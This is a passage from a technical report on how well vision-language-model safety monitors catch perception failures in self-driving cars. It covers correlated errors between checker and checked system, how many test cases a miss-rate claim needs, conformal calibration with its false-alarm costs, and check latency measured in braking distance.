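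In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) darkened, blurred or partly covered camera images of streets at three levels of severity. They report that this made vision-language models omit safety-critical objects, but their figures show only a weak effect. Qwen2-VL omitted at least one such object in 72% of unaltered images, 70% of the darkest and 86% of the most blurred. The other two models, CLIP and SigLIP, already omitted at least one in more than 90% of unaltered images, perhaps partly because the test limited how many objects they could name.

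The networks that Cheng and Li used to label every pixel provide better evidence of a common cause. With the strongest darkening, a score for how well the labels match the truth fell from 77% to 26% for DeepLabV3+ and from 64% to 49% for Mask2Former. One bad frame can therefore harm networks with different designs. However, the study gives averages for each model and does not count how often two models failed on the same image, which a dependent failure analysis needs.

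### What dependence does to the escape rate

A hazard escapes when perception misses it and the monitor then accepts the result:

escape rate = P(perception misses) × P(monitor accepts, given that perception missed)

Suppose perception misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and a monitor misses 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, the monitor also misses 10% of the hazards that perception missed, so adding it reduces undetected hazards from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

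If the monitor accepts 71% of errors, 7.1 in 10,000 escape, and the monitor has reduced escapes by a factor of only 1.4. The 71% is the average false-acceptance rate that *Verification Mirage* reports for questions about medical images. It is only an illustration here, because nobody has measured the equivalent rate for a car's VLM on a large set of missed pedestrians. False acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images, which would give roughly 3.7 to 4.9 escapes in 10,000, a reduction by a factor of 2.0 to 2.7.

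A correlation coefficient can make the same dependence look harmless. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for joint errors. If two checkers err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

With p₁ = 0.001 for perception and p₂ = 0.1 for the monitor, the results are:

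| Correlation | Escapes per 10,000 hazards | Reduction from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 5.1 times |
| 0.03 | 3.8 | 2.6 times |
| 0.064 | 7.1 | 1.4 times |
| 0.095 (the maximum) | 10 | none |

The correlation cannot exceed 0.095 because the two error rates are so different. A supplier's monitor with a correlation of "only 0.06" would therefore do almost nothing. An assessor should instead ask what share of the perception system's misses the monitor accepts.

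Developers have a strong reason to assume that a checker fails independently of what it checks, because the assumption greatly reduces the testing required. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 100 million kilometers, a fleet has to drive about 300 million kilometers without one. If the system fails only when two independent parts fail together, each part needs to fail less than once in 10,000 kilometers. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives a formula that puts the testing needed to show this at about 37,000 kilometers per part.

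Gottschalk and colleagues then tested whether neural networks meet the independence assumption. Even networks with different architectures, trained separately on separate data, made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. If two such networks each get 1% of images wrong, both are wrong on about 0.6% of images, which is about 60 times the rate for independent networks. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to simulate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but still left the errors far from independent. The experiments used small academic datasets, so the 0.60 figure may not apply to cars.

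More testing can't fully settle whether the checker fails independently of what it checks. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the reliability life-critical software needs. At that level, joint failures should be so rare that counting them would take as much testing as the assumption was meant to avoid.

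### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method's expected reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

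Individually, the programs were very reliable: six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if failures had been independent, judging by the published test statistic. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot to check for 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places.

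Some advocates of N-version programming objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) supports the original result. It repeated the experiment by giving the same specification to AI coding agents from several suppliers, with three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Many had computed the circle through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

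Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. These averages somewhat exaggerate the benefit, because one bad program produced more than half of all the single-program failures, and two other programs can easily outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that most of the group shared. Voting among repeated samples from a VLM has the same effect.

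### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a second language model as the checker removes the shared weights, but this helps less when the two models make the same errors, and on text questions they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

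Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, agreement was 2 percentage points higher when models shared a company, and 5 or 6 points higher when one model was more accurate by a typical margin. On the second, sharing a company mattered more than accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company.

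*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), which compared three leading VLMs, provides the closest evidence for images. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, both got 32% to 37% wrong. If the two models make equally many errors, each shares about half of its errors with the other. When both failed, they failed for the same reason 71% to 76% of the time, according to GPT-5's labels. In the earlier example, a second VLM that shared half of perception's misses would let about 5 in 10,000 escape. This twofold reduction would be better than the self-check's 1.4-fold reduction but far from tenfold.

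Different encoders don't guarantee different errors either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 cases in which separately trained VLMs with different encoders gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. So few cases show that this can happen, but not how often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that models from different suppliers shared confident errors on text questions more often than chance would explain.

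Gorbett and colleagues tested whether using a checker from another model family reduces shared error. They gave 15 open text models the same true and false claims, used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations, and compared the models in pairs. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In these tests, about half of the shared error came from the models' individual error rates, which changing family does not improve.

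The rarer perception's errors are, the more the escape rate depends on whether the checker's errors are correlated with them. The models in that study were wrong about a substantial share of the claims, so many of their errors would have coincided by chance. In the escape-rate example, perception errs on only 1 in 1,000 hazards, and chance accounts for just 1.0 of the 7.1 escapes. The study therefore doesn't show that accuracy matters more than diversity in a car.

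Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and counting contradictions gave a lower bound of 2% to 11%. This test would often fail to detect a missed pedestrian, because two models that overlook the person would both accept "the lane is clear" and both reject "there is a person in the lane", and those answers are consistent.

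Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is roughly

k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

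Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that such failures were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common on open-ended questions as the pairwise correlations implied, but almost never happened on multiple-choice questions. This is a reason to ask a panel of VLMs fixed questions about each kind of road user, although a yes-or-no question makes it easy for every model to give the same wrong answer.

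### Ranking the ways to add diversity

The six changes below are listed from the least to the most independence a developer can expect. The order is a judgment based on what the checker and the system it checks still share after each change, because no study has compared all six on the same missed pedestrians.

| Rank | Change to the check | Shared causes it addresses | What usually stays shared |
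|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | New prompt | Gaps in the instructions | Weights, training data, encoder, frame |
| 2 | New context | The influence of earlier reasoning | Weights, training data, encoder, frame |
| 3 | Another model from the same supplier | Some gaps in one set of weights | Much of the training data, perhaps the encoder, the frame |
| 4 | Another supplier's model | Supplier-specific data and methods | Public training data, the frame, the difficulty of the scene |
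| 5 | Another sensor | Darkness, glare or a dirty camera | Obstructions that block both sensors; gaps in training if a network interprets the data |
| 6 (strongest) | A check that involves no learning | Gaps in training | The sensor, if both use the same one; mistakes in the specification |

The first two changes take little effort and are worth making. A prompt aimed at omissions can raise recall a lot, as it did for Park and colleagues. But higher recall on a test set does not make a check independent, and neither change would support a decomposition.

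The largest step is probably from rank 4 to rank 5. Two camera models from different suppliers both struggle with a pedestrian who is barely visible, much as the students struggled with the same geometry. Lidar supplies its own light, so it can detect a person in dark clothes at night. The last two ranks work best together. A lidar-based rule that brakes for any solid object in the car's path doesn't need to recognize a pedestrian. A rule that used the same dark camera image might do worse than a second VLM. For this reason, most designs for dissimilar checkers combine a separate sensor with simple processing.

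An independent checker can still miss too many hazards. A fully independent monitor that missed 80% of hazards would let 8 in 10,000 get past both it and the perception system, more than the self-check did in the earlier example.

### A better driver with a less effective monitor

Even a monitor that uses a different sensor and no machine learning can become less effective when the system it watches changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli demonstrated this in a driving simulator (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, SAFECOMP 2022). A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used conventional processing of lidar data to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios with the same monitor.

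To measure the monitor fairly, the researchers let the network drive alone until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each trip with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's coverage was the share of crashes it prevented. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
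| Normal traffic: crashes per km, network alone | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Normal traffic: coverage of the monitor | 76% | 57% |
| Normal traffic: crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km, network alone | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice as many vehicles: coverage of the monitor | 75% | 60% |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

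More training made the network a safer driver without making the complete car safer. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more often when both drove with it. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, and the dangerous situations that remained were harder for the monitor too.

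An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage on the second version and reused that figure for the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometer, averaged over all traffic conditions. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The simulated car was far worse than any real one, and the monitor could not cause crashes by braking unnecessarily. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, but don't claim that it is common. They conclude that developers should test the driver and the monitor together after every change to the learned part.

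A self-checking VLM needs this even more, because a supplier's update can change both what perception misses and the monitor's ability to catch those misses. In the simulation, the monitor stayed the same while the driver changed.

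## Measuring and calibrating what the monitor catches

Testing the driver and the monitor together after every update requires a supply of hazardous cases. For a monitor that checks a VLM's object list, a hazardous case is a list that omits a road user in the car's path. An assessor needs to know the monitor's miss rate, which is the share of those lists it accepts, and how well the test supports that figure.

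### How many cases a test needs

A monitor that catches every hazardous case in a short test may just have been lucky. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, its chance of catching all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor with a miss rate of 10% would catch 10 cases in a row 35% of the time, but 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time. A team whose monitor has caught 29 out of 29 can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 10%. Here, 95% confidence means that a monitor with a miss rate of 10% or more would fail this test at least 95% of the time.

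Setting the chance of a lucky pass to 1 − c, where c is the confidence, and solving for n gives the formula used by Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If a monitor catches all n cases in a test, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is no higher than p, provided n is at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For a miss rate of 10%, this is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29. For 1%, it is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. When p is small, the required n is close to 3/p. If the monitor misses one case during the test, the team needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

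| Claim at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Misses fewer than 0.02% | about 15,000 | about 23,700 |

The last row corresponds to the 99.98% recall in the earlier failure-budget example.

All of these cases are perception failures, so they become rarer as perception improves, which makes the monitor harder to test. If a VLM omits a relevant pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, a team has to label about 299,000 encounters to find 299 omissions. Staged or simulated scenes can supply omissions faster, but the result then applies only to those scenes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires randomly chosen test cases and notes that a team's existing cases often don't follow the distribution of real operating conditions.

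Good monitors can fail a test that permits no misses. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would pass a 299-case test only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow some misses. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* gives an example in which a stop-sign detector must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 images. If the images are independent, 148 misses would support a miss rate below about 0.17% at 95% confidence.

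The team also has to settle the monitor's design before the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues tested systems that estimate whether a shopper is old enough to buy age-restricted goods, and set the threshold afterwards so that no minor passed. They warn that this could make a system look more reliable than one with a threshold fixed in advance. The same could happen if engineers kept rewriting a prompt until the monitor caught all 299 test cases.

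The assessor needs both the miss rate and the rate of rejecting correct outputs, measured at the same threshold, because a monitor can miss few errors while rejecting most correct outputs. The self-check that rejected 92% of LLaVA's correct object lists accepted so few wrong ones that its results would support a miss rate below about 3.4%, if the cases were independent.

### Why video frames are not separate cases

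A pedestrian in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames at ten frames per second. These frames support the 10% claim less well than 30 independent cases would, because they show the same person in the same clothes and light. If the monitor catches the omission in one frame, it will probably catch it in the next, so the other 29 frames add little evidence. The formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of models can be used to estimate how much evidence the 30 frames provide together. If their results have an average correlation of 0.9, they provide as much as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 independent cases.

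Assuming that a detector's misses are independent can greatly understate how often a system fails. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* describes an aircraft braking system that confirms a no-entry sign if its detector finds the sign in at least 6 of 12 successive images. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the system fails to confirm about 1 sign in 20,000. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but the detector misses a given sign in either all 12 images or none, the system fails to confirm 1 sign in 10. The paper assumes independence when deriving its requirements, but states that engineers cannot assume it when verifying them, because successive camera images are correlated. One of its formulas, which is deliberately pessimistic, requires 26,393 independent images to estimate the detector's miss rate to within 1.2 percentage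 points.

It is safest to count encounters that involve different people in different places. For this reason, *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used one random trajectory from each scene in its driving datasets. One of these was nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore.

### Qualifying a model before deployment

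Mahawatta Dona and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that developers qualify a VLM before putting it in a car, as well as monitoring it on the road. Their trial used the 1,000 nuScenes images from Boston described earlier. They prompted the models to list only objects from a fixed set, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, and to ignore people on sidewalks. Two people labeled the images and checked each other's work. A program then used a table of synonyms to compare each model's list with the labels, so the scoring involved no language model.

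| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that matched the labels exactly | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Average error rate per image | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |

The error rate is the number of invented and overlooked objects divided by the number of objects in either list. The differences between the models were statistically significant, although the team describes the effect as moderate.

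The case for this step is that a model acting as judge can hallucinate, and so can any model used to check it, a problem Mahawatta Dona and colleagues call recursive. This argument is strong for measurement, because a VLM that overlooks people in dark clothes would grade the monitor's worst misses as correct acceptances. Even a grader that people have spot-checked may be too inaccurate. In the *Verification Mirage* audit, a human expert agreed with the grading model on 98 of 100 samples, so the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 6%. That is accurate enough to measure a false-acceptance rate of 71%, but not one of 1%.

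The argument is weaker against using a VLM as a judge on the road. Every monitor makes mistakes, and a safety case can allow for them if a test with human labels has measured how often they occur.

The trial is an incomplete qualification test. It ranks models but sets no pass mark, and it counts an overlooked car the same as an overlooked pedestrian. The images include no night scenes or bad weather, and some must come from the same scene, because nuScenes has only 1,000 scenes and only some of them are from Boston. A team could still use the same labels to test a monitor by selecting the lists that omit a relevant road user and counting how many the monitor accepts.

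### Conformal prediction step by step

A monitor that produces a score needs a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to choose one from labeled examples so that the average error rate stays below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out a general procedure. For a monitor that estimates the probability of a collision, it works like this:

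1. Collect n cases that ended in a collision and that nobody used to train the monitor.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the monitor's estimated probability of a collision. A high score means that the monitor was badly wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the k-th score as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up".
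4. On the road, raise an alarm whenever the score is q or lower.

Suppose a team has nine collision cases, for which the monitor estimated collision probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. If the team accepts a miss rate of 20%, then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm whenever its estimate is at least 0.30. A trajectory with an estimate of 0.35 would trigger an alarm, even though that estimate means a collision is unlikely.

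The limit holds because a new collision case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the team ranks it with the other nine. The monitor misses it only if it lands in ninth or tenth place, which has a 20% chance of happening. This reasoning works even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

The method needs at least 1/α − 1 cases to be useful, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5% and 99 for 1%. At α = 5%, the team in the example would need the tenth-ranked score but has only nine scores, so the monitor would have to raise an alarm every time.

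Calibration cannot add information that the score lacks. Luo and colleagues showed this by replacing the score in a robot gripper's warning system with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of the grasps that would have succeeded.

A self-consistency score has a similar problem, because it can't distinguish an error repeated in every sample from a correct unanimous answer. In the hypothetical test at the start, 40% of the missed pedestrians were errors repeated in every sample. For any target miss rate well below 40%, conformal prediction would therefore set a threshold that also rejects every unanimous answer about an empty street.

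*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies the method to a VLM's own claims about an image, removing doubtful ones to keep the rate of unsupported claims below a chosen level. This limits invented objects but not omissions. The paper reports that simply letting the model gather more visual evidence before dropping a claim broke the guarantee on almost every split of the data. Engineers who add this step to a calibrated monitor can't assume the old guarantee still applies.

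### Calibrating a VLM in a driving simulator

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, an October 2026 study, applied conformal prediction to two open VLMs in the CARLA driving simulator. The VLMs judged trajectories from a separate planner, SimLingo, rather than their own answers. A trajectory counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision.

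The test set had 15,321 frames, of which 2,489 were unsafe. The researchers set the acceptable miss rate at 10%.

| | Unsafe trajectories flagged | False alarms on safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain verdict | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, plain verdict | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Calibration brought both Qwen and Cosmos close to the 90% target, but the monitors then raised an alarm on about half of the safe trajectories. The method could rule out neither "safe" nor "unsafe" for 37.6% of frames with Qwen and 33.6% with Cosmos. The paper suggests that a car could react differently to these ambiguous frames than to clear alarms.

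The improvement came from both calibration and a simple classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on 19,528 labeled frames to estimate danger from the VLM's internal state just before it gave its verdict. When they calibrated the VLM's own probabilities instead, the monitors flagged more than 99% of unsafe trajectories but also at least 95.6% of safe ones. The internal state apparently contained information about danger that the verdict did not reflect, much as *Encoded but Unused* found for other visual questions. A developer needs access to the model's internals to train such a classifier, so this approach would not work with a model offered only as an online service.

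Two other parts of the method raised detection. The first was a separate threshold for unsafe trajectories. Without it, safe frames dominated the calibration, and detection fell to 70.9% for Qwen and 66.7% for Cosmos. The second adjusted the threshold to each scene by giving more weight to similar calibration scenes. Without that adjustment, detection was 77.5% for Qwen and 80.5% for Cosmos.

Conformal prediction can limit misses without causing many false alarms. Luo and colleagues used only 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes to calibrate a warning system based on a conventional forecast of where nearby traffic would move. They kept misses within a 5% limit, with false alarms well below 1%. Their system had an easier task, warning when another road user was about to come too close, but the comparison suggests that the VLM score was the weak point in the CARLA study.

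### Testing the guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees a miss rate only on average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, so a monitor calibrated on the one set the team has may miss more. With nine calibration cases and a target of 20%, 1 calibration set in 20 produces a monitor that misses more than 43% of hazards. More data narrows the spread. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 cases and a 10% target, the miss rate is typically between 8% and 12%.

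This explains why conformal prediction can guarantee a 1% miss rate from 99 cases, while the earlier formula needs 299. With 99 cases, the threshold is the highest score among them, and the chance that the monitor's true miss rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. With the highest of 299 scores, the chance falls to 5%. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in one particular monitor therefore needs the larger sample.

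The average also covers all conditions, so it can hide poor detection at night, as in the earlier example. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that meets a 90% target by always being right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%. A separate threshold for each condition fixes this, but each condition then needs its own set of hazardous cases.

The guarantee also depends on road data resembling the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a team that calibrates on images from the morning and deploys in the afternoon, when the light is different and more people are out. Engineers can correct for this change by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, but only if they know how the conditions have changed.

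The CARLA study did not fully meet this assumption either. Its 40,455 frames came from 90 simulated drives through 30 scenarios, which covered sudden braking, pedestrians on the road and walls. The researchers kept all drives through a scenario on the same side of the split, so the monitor was tested only on unfamiliar scenarios. This makes the result more credible, but it also made the calibration and test data differ. The paper acknowledges that correlated frames also violate the assumption. Detection close to 90% is encouraging under those conditions, but the 2,489 unsafe test frames came from fewer than 30 scenarios, so they provide far less evidence than 2,489 separate hazards would.

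Even if the guarantee had held perfectly, the monitor could have missed 1 collision in 10. A developer could choose a stricter limit on misses, but a limit of 0.02% requires at least 4,999 collision cases and would raise the false-alarm rate above its present range of 44.5% to 51.8%.

Luo and colleagues caution that the guarantee applies to each case separately and does not prevent misses from occurring together. They consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with many vehicles. Misses did not cluster much in their driving data, but they might cluster more in a fleet of robotaxis that all run the same VLM, for example when the fleet first encounters fog.

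### When hazards are rare

Most checks on the road concern safe situations, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones. If a share r of cases is unsafe, and the monitor flags a share d of unsafe cases and a share f of safe ones, the precision of its alarms is

precision = r × d / [r × d + (1 − r) × f]

In the CARLA test set, 16% of frames were unsafe, and about one in four of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms was real. If only 1 case in 1,000 were unsafe, the monitor would raise on average 0.896 real alarms and 999 × 0.518 ≈ 517 false ones per 1,000 cases. About 1 alarm in 580 would then be real, compared with about 1 in 65 for Qwen's plain verdict. With calibration, the monitor caught many more of the dangerous trajectories, but each alarm was much less informative. Real hazards are probably rarer still. If 1 case in a million were unsafe, about 1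 in 580,000 of the calibrated monitor's alarms would be real.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about warnings to human drivers. Collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even when the detector is good, and drivers dislike false warnings.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the monitor runs. A monitor that runs twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 72 false alarms an hour. A rate of 51.8% would produce about 3,700. An average of one an hour would require a rate of about 0.014%.

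Requiring an alarm to persist for several frames can remove many false ones. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor for dangerous traffic situations on 30 minutes of uneventful driving in CARLA, and such a filter cut false alarms from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%. That still leaves about one false alarm per 100 frames, but false alarms in neighboring frames often belong to one event and would make the car brake only once.

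For this reason, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts events instead of frames. With one false-alarm event every two minutes, its RiskMonitor-G detected 33.6% to 54.0% of the episodes in which a planner's trajectory would have led to a collision. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 70.9% to 83.9%. The paper notes that its 50 minutes of test driving are too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms in that time, the data would show only that the rate is below about 3.6 an hour, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one an hour would take at least three hours of driving without a false alarm.

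The acceptable number of false alarms in a vehicle depends on how much harm each one causes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating Daimler trucks whose emergency braking allegedly reacted to misidentified objects. It lists 347 reported incidents, including 24 crashes or fires and 13 incidents with injuries. By contrast, NHTSA (2026) closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla cars with about 25,900 reported incidents and no crashes. A developer therefore can't assume that a false alarm will do as much harm in one vehicle as in another.

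If engineers can quantify the harm from missed failures and false alarms, they can calculate the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor is still worth having. *RESCUE* (2026) did this for monitors that stop a robot when it seems to be failing at a task. One monitor caught 87.9% of failures but was worth having only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 1.01%. Its threshold was set to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate on new data was 7.25%. By this measure, acting on its alarms was worse than never intervening.

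## Fitting the check into the time and hardware available

A monitor with acceptable miss and false-alarm rates still fails if its verdict arrives too late. ISO 26262 addresses this with the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) describes this interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A safety mechanism has to detect the fault and react within that interval. Testers can record exactly when a fault begins, but they currently rely on subjective judgment to decide when the hazardous event begins.

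*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the standard's scheme, divides the interval into detection (from the fault to its discovery) and reaction (from discovery until the system is in a controlled state). For a VLM monitor, it helps to separate out the decision, the time spent confirming an alarm and choosing what to do:

detection + decision + reaction ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

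According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), ISO 26262 requires developers to partition the fault tolerant time interval but gives very little guidance on how.

Engineers can set the same time budget for a missed pedestrian, even though no component has failed, by counting from the first frame in which perception should have detected the person. Cheng (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, gives the example of a perception module that runs at ten frames per second and keeps missing an object. The car keeps moving until the monitor detects the error, and if detection takes too long, even full braking can't prevent a collision.

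### The distance a check costs

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured 0.485 seconds per check for a VLM on a powerful desktop graphics card. A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 meters per second, so it travels 13.5 meters during one such check. If the monitor needs three positive results in a row before it brakes, and runs the checks one after another, the distances add up as follows:

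| | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First check (0.485 s) | 6.7 m | 13.5 m |
| Two more checks to confirm (0.97 s) | 13.5 m | 26.9 m |
| Hard braking to a stop (8 m/s²) | 12.1 m | 48.2 m |
| Total | 32.3 m | 88.6 m |

A pedestrian may also appear just after the monitor has captured a frame and go unexamined for up to another 0.485 seconds. This raises the totals to 39.0 meters at 50 km/h and 102.1 meters at 100 km/h. The example requirement for the pedestrian monitor covered people within 40 meters. At 50 km/h, the car would barely stop in time, because only one meter is left to cover the delay before the brakes take full effect. At 100 km/h, even an instant check would be too late, because braking alone takes more than 40 meters.

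These figures leave out the time the VLM takes to write its first answer, and a self-check can't start until that answer exists.

### Counting the calls

Sampling checks, which compare several answers to the same image, need many calls to the model. In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues collected three captions per image and tested each sentence against the two other captions. Their example of a GPT-4o caption has eight sentences. At that length, one image requires

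3 captions × 8 sentences × 2 other captions = 48 calls

plus three calls to write the captions. With n captions of s sentences, the number of comparisons is n(n − 1)s, so five captions would need 160. If each call took 0.485 seconds, 48 in sequence would take 23 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel about 650 meters. The comparisons involve only text and a one-word answer, so they could be faster than that, but they would have to be faster by a very large factor.

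A developer could test only the caption that the car will use, which takes 16 comparisons. Comparing whole answers takes fewer. In their later test on object lists, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues needed five calls to generate the answers and four to compare them, but the check rejected nearly every list, right or wrong.

The 48 comparisons are independent, so enough hardware could run them all at once. The delay would then be roughly that of one caption and one comparison, but the car would still need the computing power for all 48. Sending the work to a data center would remove that need but add the network's round-trip time, which *BetterCheck* also describes as an obstacle to using current models in vehicles. Self-critique in several stages gains less from parallel hardware. In MirageCheck, for example, each stage needs the output of the one before.

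### The semantic observer study

The March 2026 study by Runwal and colleagues tests whether a VLM can run fast enough to monitor driving. Their "semantic observer" is NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, which runs once or twice a second alongside the ordinary driving software. When it detects a scene that the software may misinterpret, such as traffic lights carried on a truck, it switches control to a fail-safe system. The VLM assesses the scene rather than an earlier answer of its own, so the results cover speed and detection but not self-verification.

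Without optimization, the model took about 25 seconds per frame. The abstract attributes the reduction to about half a second to a 4-bit number format called NVFP4 and to FlashAttention2, a more efficient way of doing part of the calculation. But the results contain no measurements for NVFP4, and the 0.485-second figure is for a version with ordinary 16-bit weights, so the 4-bit format can't explain most of the speed-up.

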